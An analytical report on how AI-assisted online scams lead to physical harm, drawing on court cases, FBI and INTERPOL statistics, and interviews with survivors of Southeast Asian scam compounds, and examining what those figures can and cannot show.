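# When remote AI-enabled scams lead to physical harm

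## How an online scam can end in physical harm

Online fraud usually costs its victims money, but some cases also end in captivity, injury or death. The killing of Park Min-ho, a 22-year-old South Korean student, is among the better documented. In July 2025 a recruiter in South Korea had Park open a bank account and sent him to a criminal ring in Cambodia that ran voice phishing (telephone fraud). Eight days later the same recruiter moved 51.43 million won (roughly $37,000) of criminal proceeds from Park's account into others. *Korean University Student Dies in Cambodian Voice Phishing Case*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that the ring noticed the money was gone and tortured Park to make him hand it over. His body was found in a vehicle near Bokor Mountain on 8 August.

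South Korea's National Forensic Service attributed Park's death to traumatic shock after beatings, The Korea Herald reported in *South Korean student in Cambodia was tortured to death, autopsy confirms* (2025). In May 2026 a Cambodian court sentenced six Chinese nationals to life in prison for murder involving torture and for aggravated fraud. Accounts differ on what the ring wanted from Park. The Associated Press reported in *Cambodia sentences 6 Chinese nationals to life in prison* (2026) that the ring had lured him abroad and forced him to work in a scam centre, while the recruiter's trial in South Korea focused on the bank account.

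An AI-enabled scam is a deception for gain that uses artificial intelligence (AI), for example to write or translate messages, clone a voice, make images or video, or run the whole conversation. Escalation to physical harm happens when remote deception or blackmail leads to injury, captivity, sexual assault, self-harm or death, whether the person harmed is the scammer's target or someone else. Much of it depends on an in-person step, in which someone travels, meets a stranger or receives one at home because of a remote contact.

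### Five routes to physical harm

A false offer of a job or errand can lure someone into travelling to a place where they are held captive. The offer can come from someone the target knows. *Handed Acquaintance Over to Cambodian Crime Ring for Detention*, in The Asia Business Daily, describes a second Korean case. A man had refused to take part in a fraud, so his acquaintances promised to clear his debt if he fetched a tourism contract from Cambodia. A syndicate there confined him near the Vietnamese border and used his bank account until rescuers reached him.

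A meeting arranged online can end in robbery, kidnapping or assault. The scammer poses as a date, a buyer or a business contact and uses the conversation to lure the target to a chosen place. Because the money comes more from violence than from deception, police may record only a robbery, which leaves the online scam out of fraud statistics.

Some scammers send couriers to collect cash or gold from victims who believe they are protecting their savings or paying an official. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists about 725 complaints of gold-courier scams made to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $311.8 million, an average of about $430,000 per complaint. When the pickup is at the victim's home, a criminal knows the address of someone who has valuables in the house.

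Sextortion is a form of blackmail in which a criminal threatens to publish real or fabricated sexual images unless the victim sends money or more images, or performs sexual acts. Some victims have harmed themselves or died by suicide without ever meeting the blackmailer. The FBI says shame, fear and confusion often keep victims from asking for help, so the blackmail can continue in secret.

Scammers can also draw in a third person. In March 2024 callers demanded $12,000 from William Brock, a man in his eighties in South Charleston, Ohio, as supposed bond money for a relative. Investigators concluded that the same scammer had sent Lo-Letha Toland-Hall, a 61-year-old Uber driver, to pick up a package from his house. Brock took her for an accomplice and shot her six times, killing her, as the Associated Press reported in *83-year-old man convicted of killing Uber driver* (2026). The callers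 had threatened to kill him and his family, and his lawyer argued self-defence, but a jury convicted him of murder and the judge sentenced him to 21 years to life, according to Court TV's *Man sentenced for killing Uber driver sent to his home by scammers* (2026). The scammers were still at large at the time of the verdict.

These routes sometimes overlap. Toland-Hall died on an errand that scammers normally give to a courier. Park's captivity turned into extortion when one of his captors allegedly phoned his family and threatened to "sell" him overseas unless they paid, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Six Chinese nationals involved in torture, murder of Korean college student*.

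### The defrauded and the people forced to defraud them

Some victims of online scams answer a message and lose their savings or pay a blackmailer. Criminals force others to send the messages. Many of these people work in scam compounds, guarded sites whose operators make workers run online fraud. Recruiting or holding people by deception or force to make them commit crimes is trafficking for forced criminality.

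In *A Wicked Problem* (2026), the UN human rights office (OHCHR) cites an estimate that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in scam operations. They include managers and willing participants, but OHCHR holds that most were deceived about the work or the conditions. It regards workers whom traffickers deceived, coerced or threatened into scamming as trafficked persons under international law, which makes their consent legally irrelevant. Under the related non-punishment principle, states should not prosecute trafficked people for offences they committed as a direct consequence of the trafficking.

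Governments do not always see the workers as victims. South Korea's national security adviser said that a group of 63 detained Koreans included both voluntary and involuntary participants, and that most of them should be considered offenders, according to DW. In Thailand, civil society groups reported helping some 34 people who were arrested and charged after leaving scam centres; a provincial court cleared eight of them in July 2025. These disputes are mainly about guilt, and people who set out to commit fraud can still be physically harmed. OHCHR found that even among those who may have expected to commit fraud, most did not know that their employers would detain them and subject them to severe violence.

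Anyone counting injuries has to look for the two groups in different places. People who lose money file complaints with the police or the FBI, while forced workers appear, if at all, in interviews, embassy files and rescue records. Toland-Hall belonged to neither group. The scammer only wanted her to drive for an hour, so a tally of financial losses would leave her out.

### Contact, trust, extraction

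Romance baiting shows the stages of a long scam most clearly. The scammer builds affection over weeks, then steers the victim into a fake investment. (Many people call it pig butchering, a name some researchers avoid as dehumanising.) *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders and five people defrauded by such scams. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors.

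In the contact stage, workers send messages in bulk, often pretending to have reached a wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious. The trust stage lasts weeks or months. A worker with an invented life story writes to the victim every day and gradually brings up investment as friendly advice. In the extraction stage, senior staff take over the conversation and show the victim a fake trading platform with invented profits. They sometimes allow a small real withdrawal, then charge fees when the victim tries to take out more. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked only on the contact and trust stages.

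An in-person step can enter at any of these points. A job scammer may ask the victim to travel almost at once, so that the victim is in another country before they have talked much. During the trust stage, a robber or kidnapper will press for a meeting, but a romance-baiting worker has reason to avoid one, because the person in the photographs does not exist. At the extraction stage, scammers often collect money in person because remote payment has failed. The FBI's *Scammers Use Couriers to Collect Cash in Cryptocurrency Investment Scams* (2026) describes scammers who turn to cash pickups when banks refuse the victim's transfers. Couriers collect the cash at the victim's home or in a public place, and if the victim tries to withdraw the supposed profits, the scammers may demand more payments and send couriers again.

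In short scams, all of this happens within hours. Brock's callers phoned several times in one morning, used fear where a romance scammer uses affection, and sent a driver the same day.

### What AI can do at each stage

When scammers first contact people, they can use AI to produce profiles, photographs and many versions of an opening message, in languages they don't speak. OHCHR also reports evidence that criminals use AI models to search social media for people in financial difficulty or distress over work, then approach them with false job offers. This use of AI is directly relevant to captivity because it targets the people who would become the captive workers.

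The main tool in the trust stage is the large language model, a system trained on a lot of text that can hold a conversation. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 into 2025, and all of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, or had ChatGPT rewrite a rough draft to sound like a rich professional. Face-swapping software let them pass short video calls meant to prove that the persona was real. In a small trial by the same researchers, volunteers trusted an AI chat partner more than a human one, though the trial measured trust and whether volunteers installed a harmless app, not injury.

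When scammers try to extract money, they can use AI to clone a voice, forge an identity document or fake a video. *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (KTVU, 2026) reports that the FBI includes all three in its list of criminal uses of AI. A short scam may need little more than a cloned voice, because a caller who sounds like a relative in trouble can make contact, exploit the victim's existing trust in that relative and ask for money within minutes.

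How much of a scam AI can run without people is less settled. INTERPOL (2026) warned that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, can carry out a complete fraud campaign from reconnaissance to ransom demand. Gressel and colleagues had no reports of a syndicate fully automating the trust stage, let alone a whole scam. Their interviewees said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the models, and that extraction was too important to hand to a machine. Those interviews ended in 2025, and the researchers expected the cost barrier to fall. INTERPOL's warning is about what the systems can do, so it could be correct even if most syndicates have not yet used them this way. In either case, physical steps such as driving to a house or locking a door still require a person.

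### Precedence, cause and frequency

Discussions of the subject often combine three claims that need different evidence: that online scams sometimes precede physical harm, that they cause it, and that AI makes it more frequent.

A few well-documented cases are enough to show that scams sometimes precede physical harm, and the Ohio shooting is enough on its own. The evidence can come from autopsies, court judgments or survivor testimony, but none of these gives a rate. OHCHR interviewed 19 survivors in depth, all selected because they were victims, so their accounts can describe the violence in compounds but not the share of workers who suffer it. Official counts come closer to a rate but have their own defects. Yonhap's *Joint team of Korean, Cambodian police apprehends 289 scam suspects* (2026) reports that the South Korean embassy in Cambodia received 477 reports of Koreans kidnapped or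 detained in scam-related cases before a joint police task force began work in December 2025, and 33 over the following year. The drop is steep, but Yonhap does not state how long a period the 477 covers, and the number of reports to an embassy may differ from the number of kidnappings.

A scam caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Sometimes the sequence of events makes this nearly certain. Brock had no reason to expect Toland-Hall, and she had no reason to visit him, until a scammer dealt with them both. The jury's verdict is consistent with this, because a court decides who is responsible for a killing, and a scammer's lie and a gunman's decision can both be necessary for the same death. Causation is harder to establish when someone dies by suicide after blackmail, because suicide seldom has a single cause and some victims were in difficulty before the first threat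 arrived. Message logs can show when threats were sent and what they said, but estimating their effect across many people requires studies that compare victims with similar people who were not blackmailed.

The claim about AI concerns its marginal contribution, meaning the harm that would not have occurred without it. Finding AI in a case does not prove that it made this difference, since a human scammer might have managed just as well. Not every case involves AI. The Asia Business Daily's account of the recruiter's trial mentions neither AI nor an online approach; an older student at Park's university helped send him to Cambodia. Park's death is strong evidence of what the scam industry does to people, but it doesn't show that AI contributed.

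The expected number of people harmed through an in-person step can be written as N × m × h, where N is the number of scams, m is the share of them that reach an in-person step, and h is the share of those steps that end in injury, captivity or death. AI plausibly raises N because it makes messages easier to produce. It could raise or lower m, since a more convincing persona may persuade more people to travel or open the door, but may also persuade more of them to pay by bank transfer, which makes a visit unnecessary. AI affects h least, because h depends on what people do once they are face to face. For blackmail without a meeting, the expected number of people harmed is instead the number threatened times the share who come to harm.

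Most of the available figures bear on the early part of this product or on money. INTERPOL estimates that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods, which gives criminals a motive to do more of it but does not measure injuries. The FBI labeled 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints it received in 2025 (2.2%) as "AI related", with losses of $893 million. Complainants can report only the AI they noticed or suspected, so the true share may well be higher. The FBI's tables rank crimes by complaints and by dollars, and do not count people hurt. This gap matters to the companies that build AI, which use threat models (accounts of who could misuse a system, how, and with what harm) to help decide what to guard against. They cannot determine how much violence their own systems add from evidence that scams are sometimes violent.

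AI may also affect the two groups of victims, the people defrauded and the workers held in compounds, differently. If AI becomes cheaper than captive labour, syndicates could defraud more people while holding fewer workers, and harm could fall inside the compounds while rising outside them. If AI mainly helps recruiters find desperate people and write job offers in their own languages, the compounds could fill faster. Only separate counts for the two groups would show which is happening.

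## What official statistics count and what they miss

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, up 26% from 2024. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion, far more than any other category, according to a brochure on the FBI's complaint site.

These are counts of complaints rather than people, and some people file more than one. Analysts assign each complaint at most one crime type. The 26 types in the published table add up to 768,452 complaints, so about 240,000, nearly a quarter of the total, have no published type.

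### What the "AI Related" label measures

The FBI began labelling complaints "AI Related" in 2025. The 2.2% of complaints with the label account for about 4.3% of all reported losses. The mean loss was about $39,900 for a labelled complaint and $20,700 for complaints overall. Most of that difference comes from the kind of fraud involved rather than the use of AI.

Investment scams cause large losses with or without AI, and they make up about 19% of the AI-labelled complaints but only 7% of all complaints. If labelled investment complaints had involved the average loss for investment fraud, and other labelled complaints the average loss for everything else, the labelled group would still have had a mean loss of about $33,600. The mix of crimes therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap in mean loss between labelled complaints and all complaints. Without investment fraud, the means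 are about $14,500 for labelled complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

Dividing the FBI's losses by its complaint counts shows that the difference runs in both directions within individual crime types:

| Crime type | AI-labelled complaints | Mean loss, AI-labelled | Mean loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise (impersonating a firm's executive or supplier) | 135 | $224,100 | $123,000 |
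| Tech or customer support | 574 | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Confidence/romance | 626 | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $1,700 | $1,400 |

In romance and tech support scams, people who mentioned AI lost less on average. The business email figure is based on only 135 complaints, so a few large transfers could account for it.

The label also doesn't reliably identify scams that used AI. The FBI applies it to complaints that mention artificial intelligence. That includes complaints from people who suspect a cloned voice and, on a literal reading, from people who put money into a fake fund advertised as trading with AI. People who lose a lot may also look harder into how it happened and so be more likely to mention AI, in which case large losses would make the label more likely.

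The FBI acknowledges that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved. In the confidence/romance category, which also covers calls from a supposed relative in trouble, only 2.7% of complaints mention AI. Yet all 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT every day. The insiders were not a random sample of scammers, but the gap is too wide for 2.7% to be a credible measure of AI use in romance scams. Complaints from people aged 60 and over mention AI less often (1.6%) than those from people aged 17 or younger (2.7%). Either scammers use AI less on older people or older people recognise it less often, and the complaints don't show which.

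### How the FBI records violence

The FBI publishes no count of complainants who were injured, met a scammer in person or died. Its one category for violence is "Threats of Violence", which rose from 1,360 complaints in 2024 to 4,826 in 2025. Of the 2025 complaints, 95 were labeled as involving AI. The category excludes threats made during extortion. The FBI counts those as extortion, along with threats to publish images or have the victim prosecuted, so the published tables don't show how many scammers threatened to hurt someone.

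The Ohio shooting shows how official statistics can miss a death that results from a scam. Brock's callers first demanded bond money for a relative, which the FBI classifies as confidence/romance fraud. They then threatened to kill him, which falls under extortion. An analyst would have to choose one of the two categories, and neither records the death of the driver Brock killed.

The bureau reports gold-courier scams separately, so it can identify at least one kind of in-person step. It publishes the number of complaints and the money lost, but not what happened when the courier came to collect.

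Recording harm mainly in money also changes which crimes look serious. Extortion ranks second of the 26 crime types by complaints but 17th by losses, and threats of violence rank 25th by losses. People under 20 filed 13,110 extortion complaints, with a mean loss of about $131. An agency, bank or AI company that set its priorities by dollar losses would put these cases near the bottom, even though extortion includes sextortion, about which the center received more than 75,000 submissions.

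One figure in the FBI's report comes close to a rate of physical danger. In Operation Level Up, agents identify and contact people who are being drawn into cryptocurrency investment scams. In 2025 they notified 3,780 victims, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed, and referred 38, or about one in a hundred, to a specialist for suicide intervention. The figure includes only referrals, so it cannot show how many people attempted suicide or died. The operation reached only people the FBI could identify, and learning of the loss may have set off some of the crises. The bureau does not report how many of the 38 had encountered AI.

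### INTERPOL's notices, losses and offender profile

INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) reports that fraud-related Notices and Diffusions, the alerts and cooperation requests that one country's police circulate to others, rose by 54% between 2024 and 2025. The count includes those with an offence code for banking, financial or commercial fraud. More fraud would raise this number, but so would greater police use of the system, and INTERPOL lists the increase as a sign that police are collaborating more effectively. European countries issued 38% of the alerts and countries in Asia and the Pacific 28%, which partly reflects which countries use the system most.

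INTERPOL also puts global fraud losses in 2025 at $442 billion. The estimate comes from a survey report by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry group, and Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection. Surveys can capture losses that nobody reported to the police, but they depend on people's memories, and a few very large claims can change the total by billions when researchers scale answers up to whole populations. Neither figure includes physical harm. INTERPOL writes that in the most severe cases victims have resorted to suicide, but it gives no number.

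INTERPOL's profile of fraud offenders rates criminal groups on attributes such as sophistication, adaptability and ability to corrupt. It rates their violence as "moderate", based on information from member countries and INTERPOL's own operational units. INTERPOL comments that this rating almost surely points to a need to make police more aware of the suffering that fraudsters inflict, so it treats the rating partly as evidence of what police notice. An officer who handles fraud sees bank transfers, and may never hear about it if the same gang beats its workers in another country.

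National forecasts have a similar weakness. INTERPOL found that member countries in Asia and the Pacific expected fraud to do only minor harm to health over the next three to five years. Yet OHCHR cites satellite imagery and reports from the ground that place 74% of all scam compounds in the Mekong sub-region. The countries may have taken the question to be more about hospitals than physical injuries, because INTERPOL sometimes calls this domain the health "sector".

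### The claim that AI makes fraud 4.5 times as profitable

INTERPOL's footnote for this estimate leads to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Jacqueline Burns Koven, the firm's head of cyber threat intelligence, explained the calculation to a US Senate committee in January. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026) compares cryptocurrency scams that had made visible payments to Chinese AI vendors with scams that had no such payments on record. The vendors, many of them on the messaging service Telegram, sell face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models.

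The first group took an average of $3.2 million per operation and the second $719,000, a ratio of about 4.5. INTERPOL's word "profitable" goes beyond the data, because Chainalysis measured revenue without subtracting the cost of software, staff or money laundering.

Median daily revenue was $4,838 for scams linked to AI software and $518 for other scams, so a few giant scams do not explain the gap. The first group also received about nine times as many transfers per day. Burns Koven takes this as a sign that AI lets scammers reach and manage more victims at once, but it fits equally well with large operations buying more tools of every kind. By a similar comparison in the same testimony, scams that use phishing kits (ready-made software for fake websites) are 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and those that buy social media accounts in bulk are 238 times more effective.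 A batch of accounts is unlikely to multiply a scam's takings by 238. More likely, established operations buy such accounts and small ones do not, and the same could be true of AI software.

A second problem biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Burns Koven notes that many scams buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which Chainalysis cannot see. A compound that paid for ChatGPT by credit card would count as a scam without AI, even if its workers used it all day. If AI does raise takings, including such scams in the comparison group makes its effect look too small. The real effect could therefore be above or below 4.5. A better test would follow the same operations before and after their first payment to an AI vendor, or compare operations of similar size.

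Chainalysis also has a commercial interest, because it sells fraud-detection software that the testimony recommends to Congress, though that does not make the numbers wrong.

### Unreported losses and unlinked injuries

Complaint totals leave out most of the money lost to scams. The Consumer Federation of America's *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing* (2026) puts the true cost to Americans at 7 to 25 times the reported $21 billion, based on estimates of under-reporting from the FBI, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and others. According to New Kerala's *China-Linked Scams Drain Billions from US Seniors, Senators Warn*, Kathy Stokes of AARP, an organisation for older Americans, told senators that the FTC first reported $12.8 billion stolen in 2024 and later revised its estimate to $196 billion, about 15 times as much.

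These adjustments are rough. Twenty-five times $21 billion is $525 billion, so the upper estimate for the United States alone exceeds the $442 billion that INTERPOL cites for the whole world, and at least one of the two figures must be badly wrong.

Nobody can apply such a multiplier to injuries, because they go uncounted for a different reason. People hide financial losses out of shame, and the police never hear of them. A killing or a serious assault usually does reach the authorities, but they file it without the scam. Often both records exist and only the connection between them is missing. Death records give a medical cause and a manner of death, such as homicide, suicide or accident. Park Min-ho was beaten to death and Lo-Letha Toland-Hall was shot dead, so someone counting deaths by cause would have no reason to group them. When a person dies by suicide after blackmail, the messages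 may be on a phone that no one examines.

Workers in scam compounds can be missing from the statistics once they leave. According to OHCHR, some 7,000 people left compounds along the border between Thailand and Myanmar in just over two weeks in February 2025. OHCHR attributes the lack of detailed data on this workforce partly to persistent gaps in screening people after their release. If officials do not screen a trafficked person, official records may list that person only as a deportee, someone who overstayed a visa or a fraud suspect. The 34 people whom Thai authorities arrested and charged after they left scam centres were recorded as defendants, regardless of what had happened to them inside.

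INTERPOL reports that Operation Liberterra III led to more than 3,700 arrests and identified 4,414 victims across 119 countries. The operation covered human trafficking and migrant smuggling in general, and INTERPOL does not say how many of the victims came from scam centres.

### Whether any dataset makes the link

Neither the FBI nor INTERPOL publishes figures that link individual online scams to later injuries or deaths. The closest official count is the South Korean embassy's tally of Koreans kidnapped or detained in scam-related cases in Cambodia. It connects scams to physical harm because embassy staff start with the harm and note whether a scam was involved, whereas a complaint center starts with the fraud. But the tally covers only Koreans in Cambodia and does not show whether anyone used AI.

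The AI Incident Database, the best known of several such databases, collects published accounts, mostly news stories, of harm in which an AI system played a part. An entry can describe both a scam and a death that followed from it. But a case usually appears only if a journalist covered it and knew about the AI, so the number of entries grows with press interest as well as with harm. The database can supply cases for closer study, but it can't show how often scams lead to physical harm, because it doesn't count the scams in which nobody was physically harmed.

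Counting online scams that lead to physical harm would require a small change to existing forms. The FBI could ask complainants whether they met the scammer in person and whether anyone was hurt, and police and coroners could note when an online contact led up to an assault or a death.

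## Interviews with people trafficked into scam compounds

Police and complaint statistics leave out most of the people held in scam compounds, so the evidence about their treatment comes mainly from people who got out. OHCHR's study is the fullest recent account. OHCHR staff interviewed 19 survivors remotely between July and September 2025. They were 12 men, four women and three LGBTIQ+ people from ten countries, including Bangladesh, China, South Africa, Syria and Viet Nam. Traffickers had taken them to compounds in Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates. All but two had entered the compounds since 2023.

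OHCHR also used testimony from 45 other survivors. Three sent written statements, a partner organisation documented the accounts of 12, and the accounts of the other 30 came from UN publications, civil society reports and the press. Only the 19 took part in OHCHR's survey, so each person counts for about five percentage points in the survey results.

### Violence, deprivation and death

All the survivors told OHCHR that they had suffered or witnessed severe mistreatment amounting to torture. Much of it followed missed targets. A Thai survivor said managers demanded $9,500 a day, and that workers who fell short faced fines, beatings or sale to a harsher compound. Managers punished low-performing teams publicly at morning assemblies and locked rule-breakers in dark rooms for days. A Bangladeshi survivor said his captors ordered him to beat other workers, so captives inflicted some of the injuries.

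Survivors described working 16 to 19 hours a day. Managers withheld food as a punishment, and one man said his group ate almost nothing for 15 to 20 days, until they could not stand. Disease spread in the crowded dormitories, and a Vietnamese woman came home with tuberculosis. Some survivors received no medical treatment, even in an emergency.

Women reported sexual abuse by compound operators and other workers, and men reported sexual humiliation as punishment. Experts told OHCHR that sexual violence against both women and men had risen dramatically since 2024. They based this on cases that reached aid groups, and thousands of people left the compounds in early 2025, so part of the rise may be due to more survivors being free to report. The most severe cases in the study, those of 12 women who said they had been raped and made pregnant in Myanmar, come from a Thai newspaper, not from OHCHR's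 own interviews.

Survivors often mentioned deaths. Some had seen people fall from balconies and roofs while trying to escape, and a Vietnamese man said his captors had killed his friend. Others had stopped hearing from people they knew and feared they were dead. Court findings are firmer evidence. In September 2025 a Chinese court convicted traffickers of killing ten people who had disobeyed compound operators or tried to escape from centres in Kokang, Myanmar.

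Captors also made money from the workers directly. A Bangladeshi survivor saw a written contract only after he arrived. It bound him for 18 months and required him to earn the company $200,000. Fines and inflated charges then built up as debt. Two survivors had to pay "bills" of more than $3,000 and $4,500 before they could leave. Another survivor's captors demanded a ransom of $30,000, and OHCHR cites reports of demands as high as $100,000. To make families pay, traffickers showed them a relative being tortured on video calls.

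Release did not always end the harm. Police or immigration officers detained many survivors for days or months, and some demanded money from them. Many came home with depression, nightmares or post-traumatic stress disorder, and one had considered suicide. Few were officially recognised as victims. According to a US government report cited by OHCHR, authorities in Laos removed 6,364 people from one special economic zone between September 2022 and December 2024 and formally recognised 25 of them (0.4%) as trafficking victims.

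### Recruitment, step by step

The 19 survivors OHCHR interviewed had accepted ordinary-sounding jobs as programmers, interpreters, salespeople, restaurant staff or drivers. Eleven had a graduate degree, but nine were unemployed or working part-time when they received the offer. Thirteen said the promised pay was a very important or the most important reason for accepting. Experts told OHCHR that recruiters have learned to avoid offering suspiciously high salaries, though one Bangladeshi engineer was promised more than five times what he earned at a textile factory.

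Contact often starts on social media, most often Facebook, sometimes in groups where people look for legitimate work. The recruiter soon moves the conversation to a private messaging app such as Telegram, WhatsApp, Signal or LINE, where encryption keeps the platform that carried the advert from seeing the later messages.

Recruiters then run a selection process that looks professional. Survivors described several rounds of interviews, videos of pleasant offices and requests for official documents. One took a typing test over Zoom, and a Sri Lankan man sent in videos to show his typing and spoken English. These tests make the employer seem real and measure skills that an online scammer needs. Recruiters may also say the job is easy to leave. One told a South African woman that she could leave within three months without penalty.

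The recruiter then hurries the candidate, and some survivors had to leave within days of hearing about the job. Under pressure, the Bangladeshi engineer resigned, and his family mortgaged their farm and pond and took out a bank loan to pay the recruiter's $3,000 fee. By then, refusing to travel would have left them with the debt and no salary.

The recruiter usually arranges the flight and often a tourist visa, which is cheaper and quicker to get. Recruiters sometimes falsely promise to turn it into a work permit later. The visa does not allow the traveller to work, and overstaying it can bring penalties. Several survivors said someone met them before passport control and led them to a particular line, which OHCHR regards as a possible sign of collusion by officials.

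Most survivors reported that operators took their passports at the compound, often on the pretext of processing a visa. Many operators also take phones. Survivors from outside the region, who would need visas to travel on legally, felt especially trapped. The deception becomes captivity at this point, after the victim has willingly taken an in-person step.

OHCHR also received reports of traffickers abducting people, and of compounds buying and selling workers who were already captive.

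### Friends, acquaintances and AI-made job adverts

OHCHR found that seven of the 19 survivors (37%) had been recruited by someone they personally knew and trusted, and another seven (37%) first heard about the job from a person they trusted. Only five, about a quarter, found it through a "cold" search on social media. If recruiters use AI to write convincing adverts in many languages, most captives might be expected to have answered an advert from a stranger.

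*A new type of victim?* (Franceschini, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result from a larger group of survivors of the online scam industry. Of the 62 whose testimony it used, 79%, or about 49 people, had found the job through acquaintances. OHCHR's two trusted routes account for 14 of 19 people, or 74%. Even if both samples were random, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 51% to 88% for OHCHR and 67% to 87% for the larger study. Together, the studies make it likely that personal contacts played a part in most such cases, but they don't establish the exact share.

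Some of the friends were complicit. A man from Bangladesh, working in Dubai, was sent to a compound by his own roommate. An Indian survivor had known his recruiter for five years, and the recruiter showed him his supposed office on a video call. One woman did not report her recruiter because it was her sister. In other cases the friend believed the offer. *Inside Southeast Asia's scam compounds*, by the University of Toronto researcher Hansen (2026), includes an interview with Akshit, an educated Indian who had worked in banks and call centres. He said a friend had told him about someone who knew of a job in Cambodia at twice his Indian pay.

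Conditions in the compounds help explain why friends matter so much in recruitment. Managers offered one Vietnamese survivor $300 to $500 for each new recruit, and another survivor heard offers of up to $2,000 at morning assemblies. A third could leave only if he found two people to take his place. A captive under that pressure will find it easiest to persuade people who already trust him. One Bangladeshi man had to appear in a recruitment video and later learned that it had persuaded other Bangladeshis to come.

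In seven of the 19 cases, the victim already trusted the recruiter, and a better-written advert would have added little to the recruiter's influence. In its warnings about AI in recruitment, OHCHR cites other organisations' reports, not its own interviews, and it does not identify AI-made material in any of the five cold searches.

The survey does not rule out a role for AI, because an advert can reach a victim through a friend. One Thai woman's partner forwarded her a Facebook post about a restaurant job, and a friend who worked legitimately in Cambodia told her the hiring process looked normal. A more convincing post would have made her more likely to accept the job, even though the survey might count her among those who heard through a trusted person. OHCHR's category of trusted recruiters also includes people whom the victim had met on social media or gaming platforms, and a recruiter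 could use AI to build that kind of friendship.

*UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centers is surging* (Farge, 2026) reports a July 2026 warning from the UN migration agency that traffickers had used social media to lure people from more than 80 countries into the compounds. This is compatible with OHCHR's finding, because a friend can pass on an offer through social media. A survey that asked people where they first saw the offer and who vouched for it would separate the roles of social media and friends.

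### Who is missing from the interviews

Survivor accounts are likely to understate the worst outcomes, because researchers cannot interview people who died in the compounds and can seldom interview those still inside. The accounts are also likely to overstate how often workers suffer violence, because people who went willingly, earned money and left without trouble are hard to find. They have little reason to approach an aid group and good reason to avoid the police. Nobody knows which error is larger. Civil society groups told OHCHR, however, that people who had entered knowing about the scams described the same abuse and coercion as those whom recruiters had deceived.

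Aid groups also affect who gets interviewed. Gressel and colleagues found participants through referrals from non-governmental organisations, survivor networks and established contacts. They interviewed only people who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to take part. This was the right choice ethically, but it probably left out some of the most badly injured. Survivors may also refer researchers to others from the same village or circle of friends, so samples gathered through referrals can exaggerate how often friends recruit each other.

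The University of Liverpool's *Forced to scam*, which drew on interviews with eight professionals, including three survivor leaders, describes considerable obstacles to reaching survivors, even for civil society groups that help them. Groups tend to reach people whose languages they speak and whose countries they work in. None of the 19 survivors OHCHR interviewed came from Indonesia, although the Indonesian embassy in Cambodia had received 12,940 requests for help getting home by September 2026.

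Survivors may also have reasons to shape their accounts. Someone facing fraud charges will want to stress deception and force, while someone who feels ashamed may leave out sexual violence or what they did to other captives. Researchers can check some claims against other evidence. Gressel and colleagues mapped one operation from insiders' accounts and floor plans sketched by trafficking victims, and human-resources staff confirmed its staffing figures. For safety, the researchers worked from notes instead of recordings.

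The available studies are not fully independent. Ling Li and Ivan Franceschini worked on both the 62-survivor study, which OHCHR cites, and the study by Gressel and colleagues. Some survivors may appear in more than one sample. The studies' agreement on violence is more convincing than their agreement on percentages, because survivors from different countries, held at different sites, described similar punishments, and courts have since convicted some of the people responsible for killings.

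### How many people work in the compounds

OHCHR's estimate of at least 300,000 workers from 66 countries comes from other sources. Its endnote cites statements by UN experts and INTERPOL, which give the number only as "hundreds of thousands", and a May 2024 report by the United States Institute of Peace. The estimate therefore predates the large raids of 2025 and 2026, and it covers the whole workforce, not only captives.

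National estimates are just as rough. The Associated Press (2026) puts the former workforce in Cambodia at about 100,000, and a report that OHCHR cites gives the same figure for Myanmar. Satellite images can show buildings, but not how many people sleep in them or whether those people are free to leave.

Counts of nationalities are more exact but less informative. INTERPOL recorded trafficked people of 66 nationalities in the first quarter of 2025 and nearly 80 by the end of the year. ChinaTechNews' *Asian Online Scam Victims Lost Upto $114 Billion In 2025* (2026) says the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) reported in July 2026 that workers from at least 80 countries and territories had entered compounds in the Mekong region, some willingly and some through trafficking. One newly identified person can add a nationality, so the count can rise even if the workforce shrinks. The rise does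 show that recruiters reach well beyond the Chinese speakers who made up most of the early victims. INTERPOL reports growing demand for Spanish and Portuguese speakers as syndicates target South America.

### Raids, releases and relocation

Raids have freed many people but have not always closed the sites. Myanmar's KK Park was among the compounds that released workers in February 2025, yet a raid there in October reportedly freed more than 1,000 people in a single day. Observers told OHCHR that scam centres often resume operating or move after a raid and replace the released workers with new recruits. One expert said some operations can relocate within 24 hours. Survivors described managers who knew about inspections in advance and hid workers in other buildings until the officers left.

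Cambodia has since carried out a much larger campaign. Senior minister Chhay Sinarith, who leads the country's anti-scam commission, said authorities had raided 624 sites and rescued and deported 58,266 foreigners between July 2025 and 20 August 2026 (ABC News, *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds*, 2026). In November he gave new totals for the period up to October of 972 locations, 23,760 foreigners repatriated and 5,032 suspects in pre-trial detention (Xinhua, *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations*, 2026).

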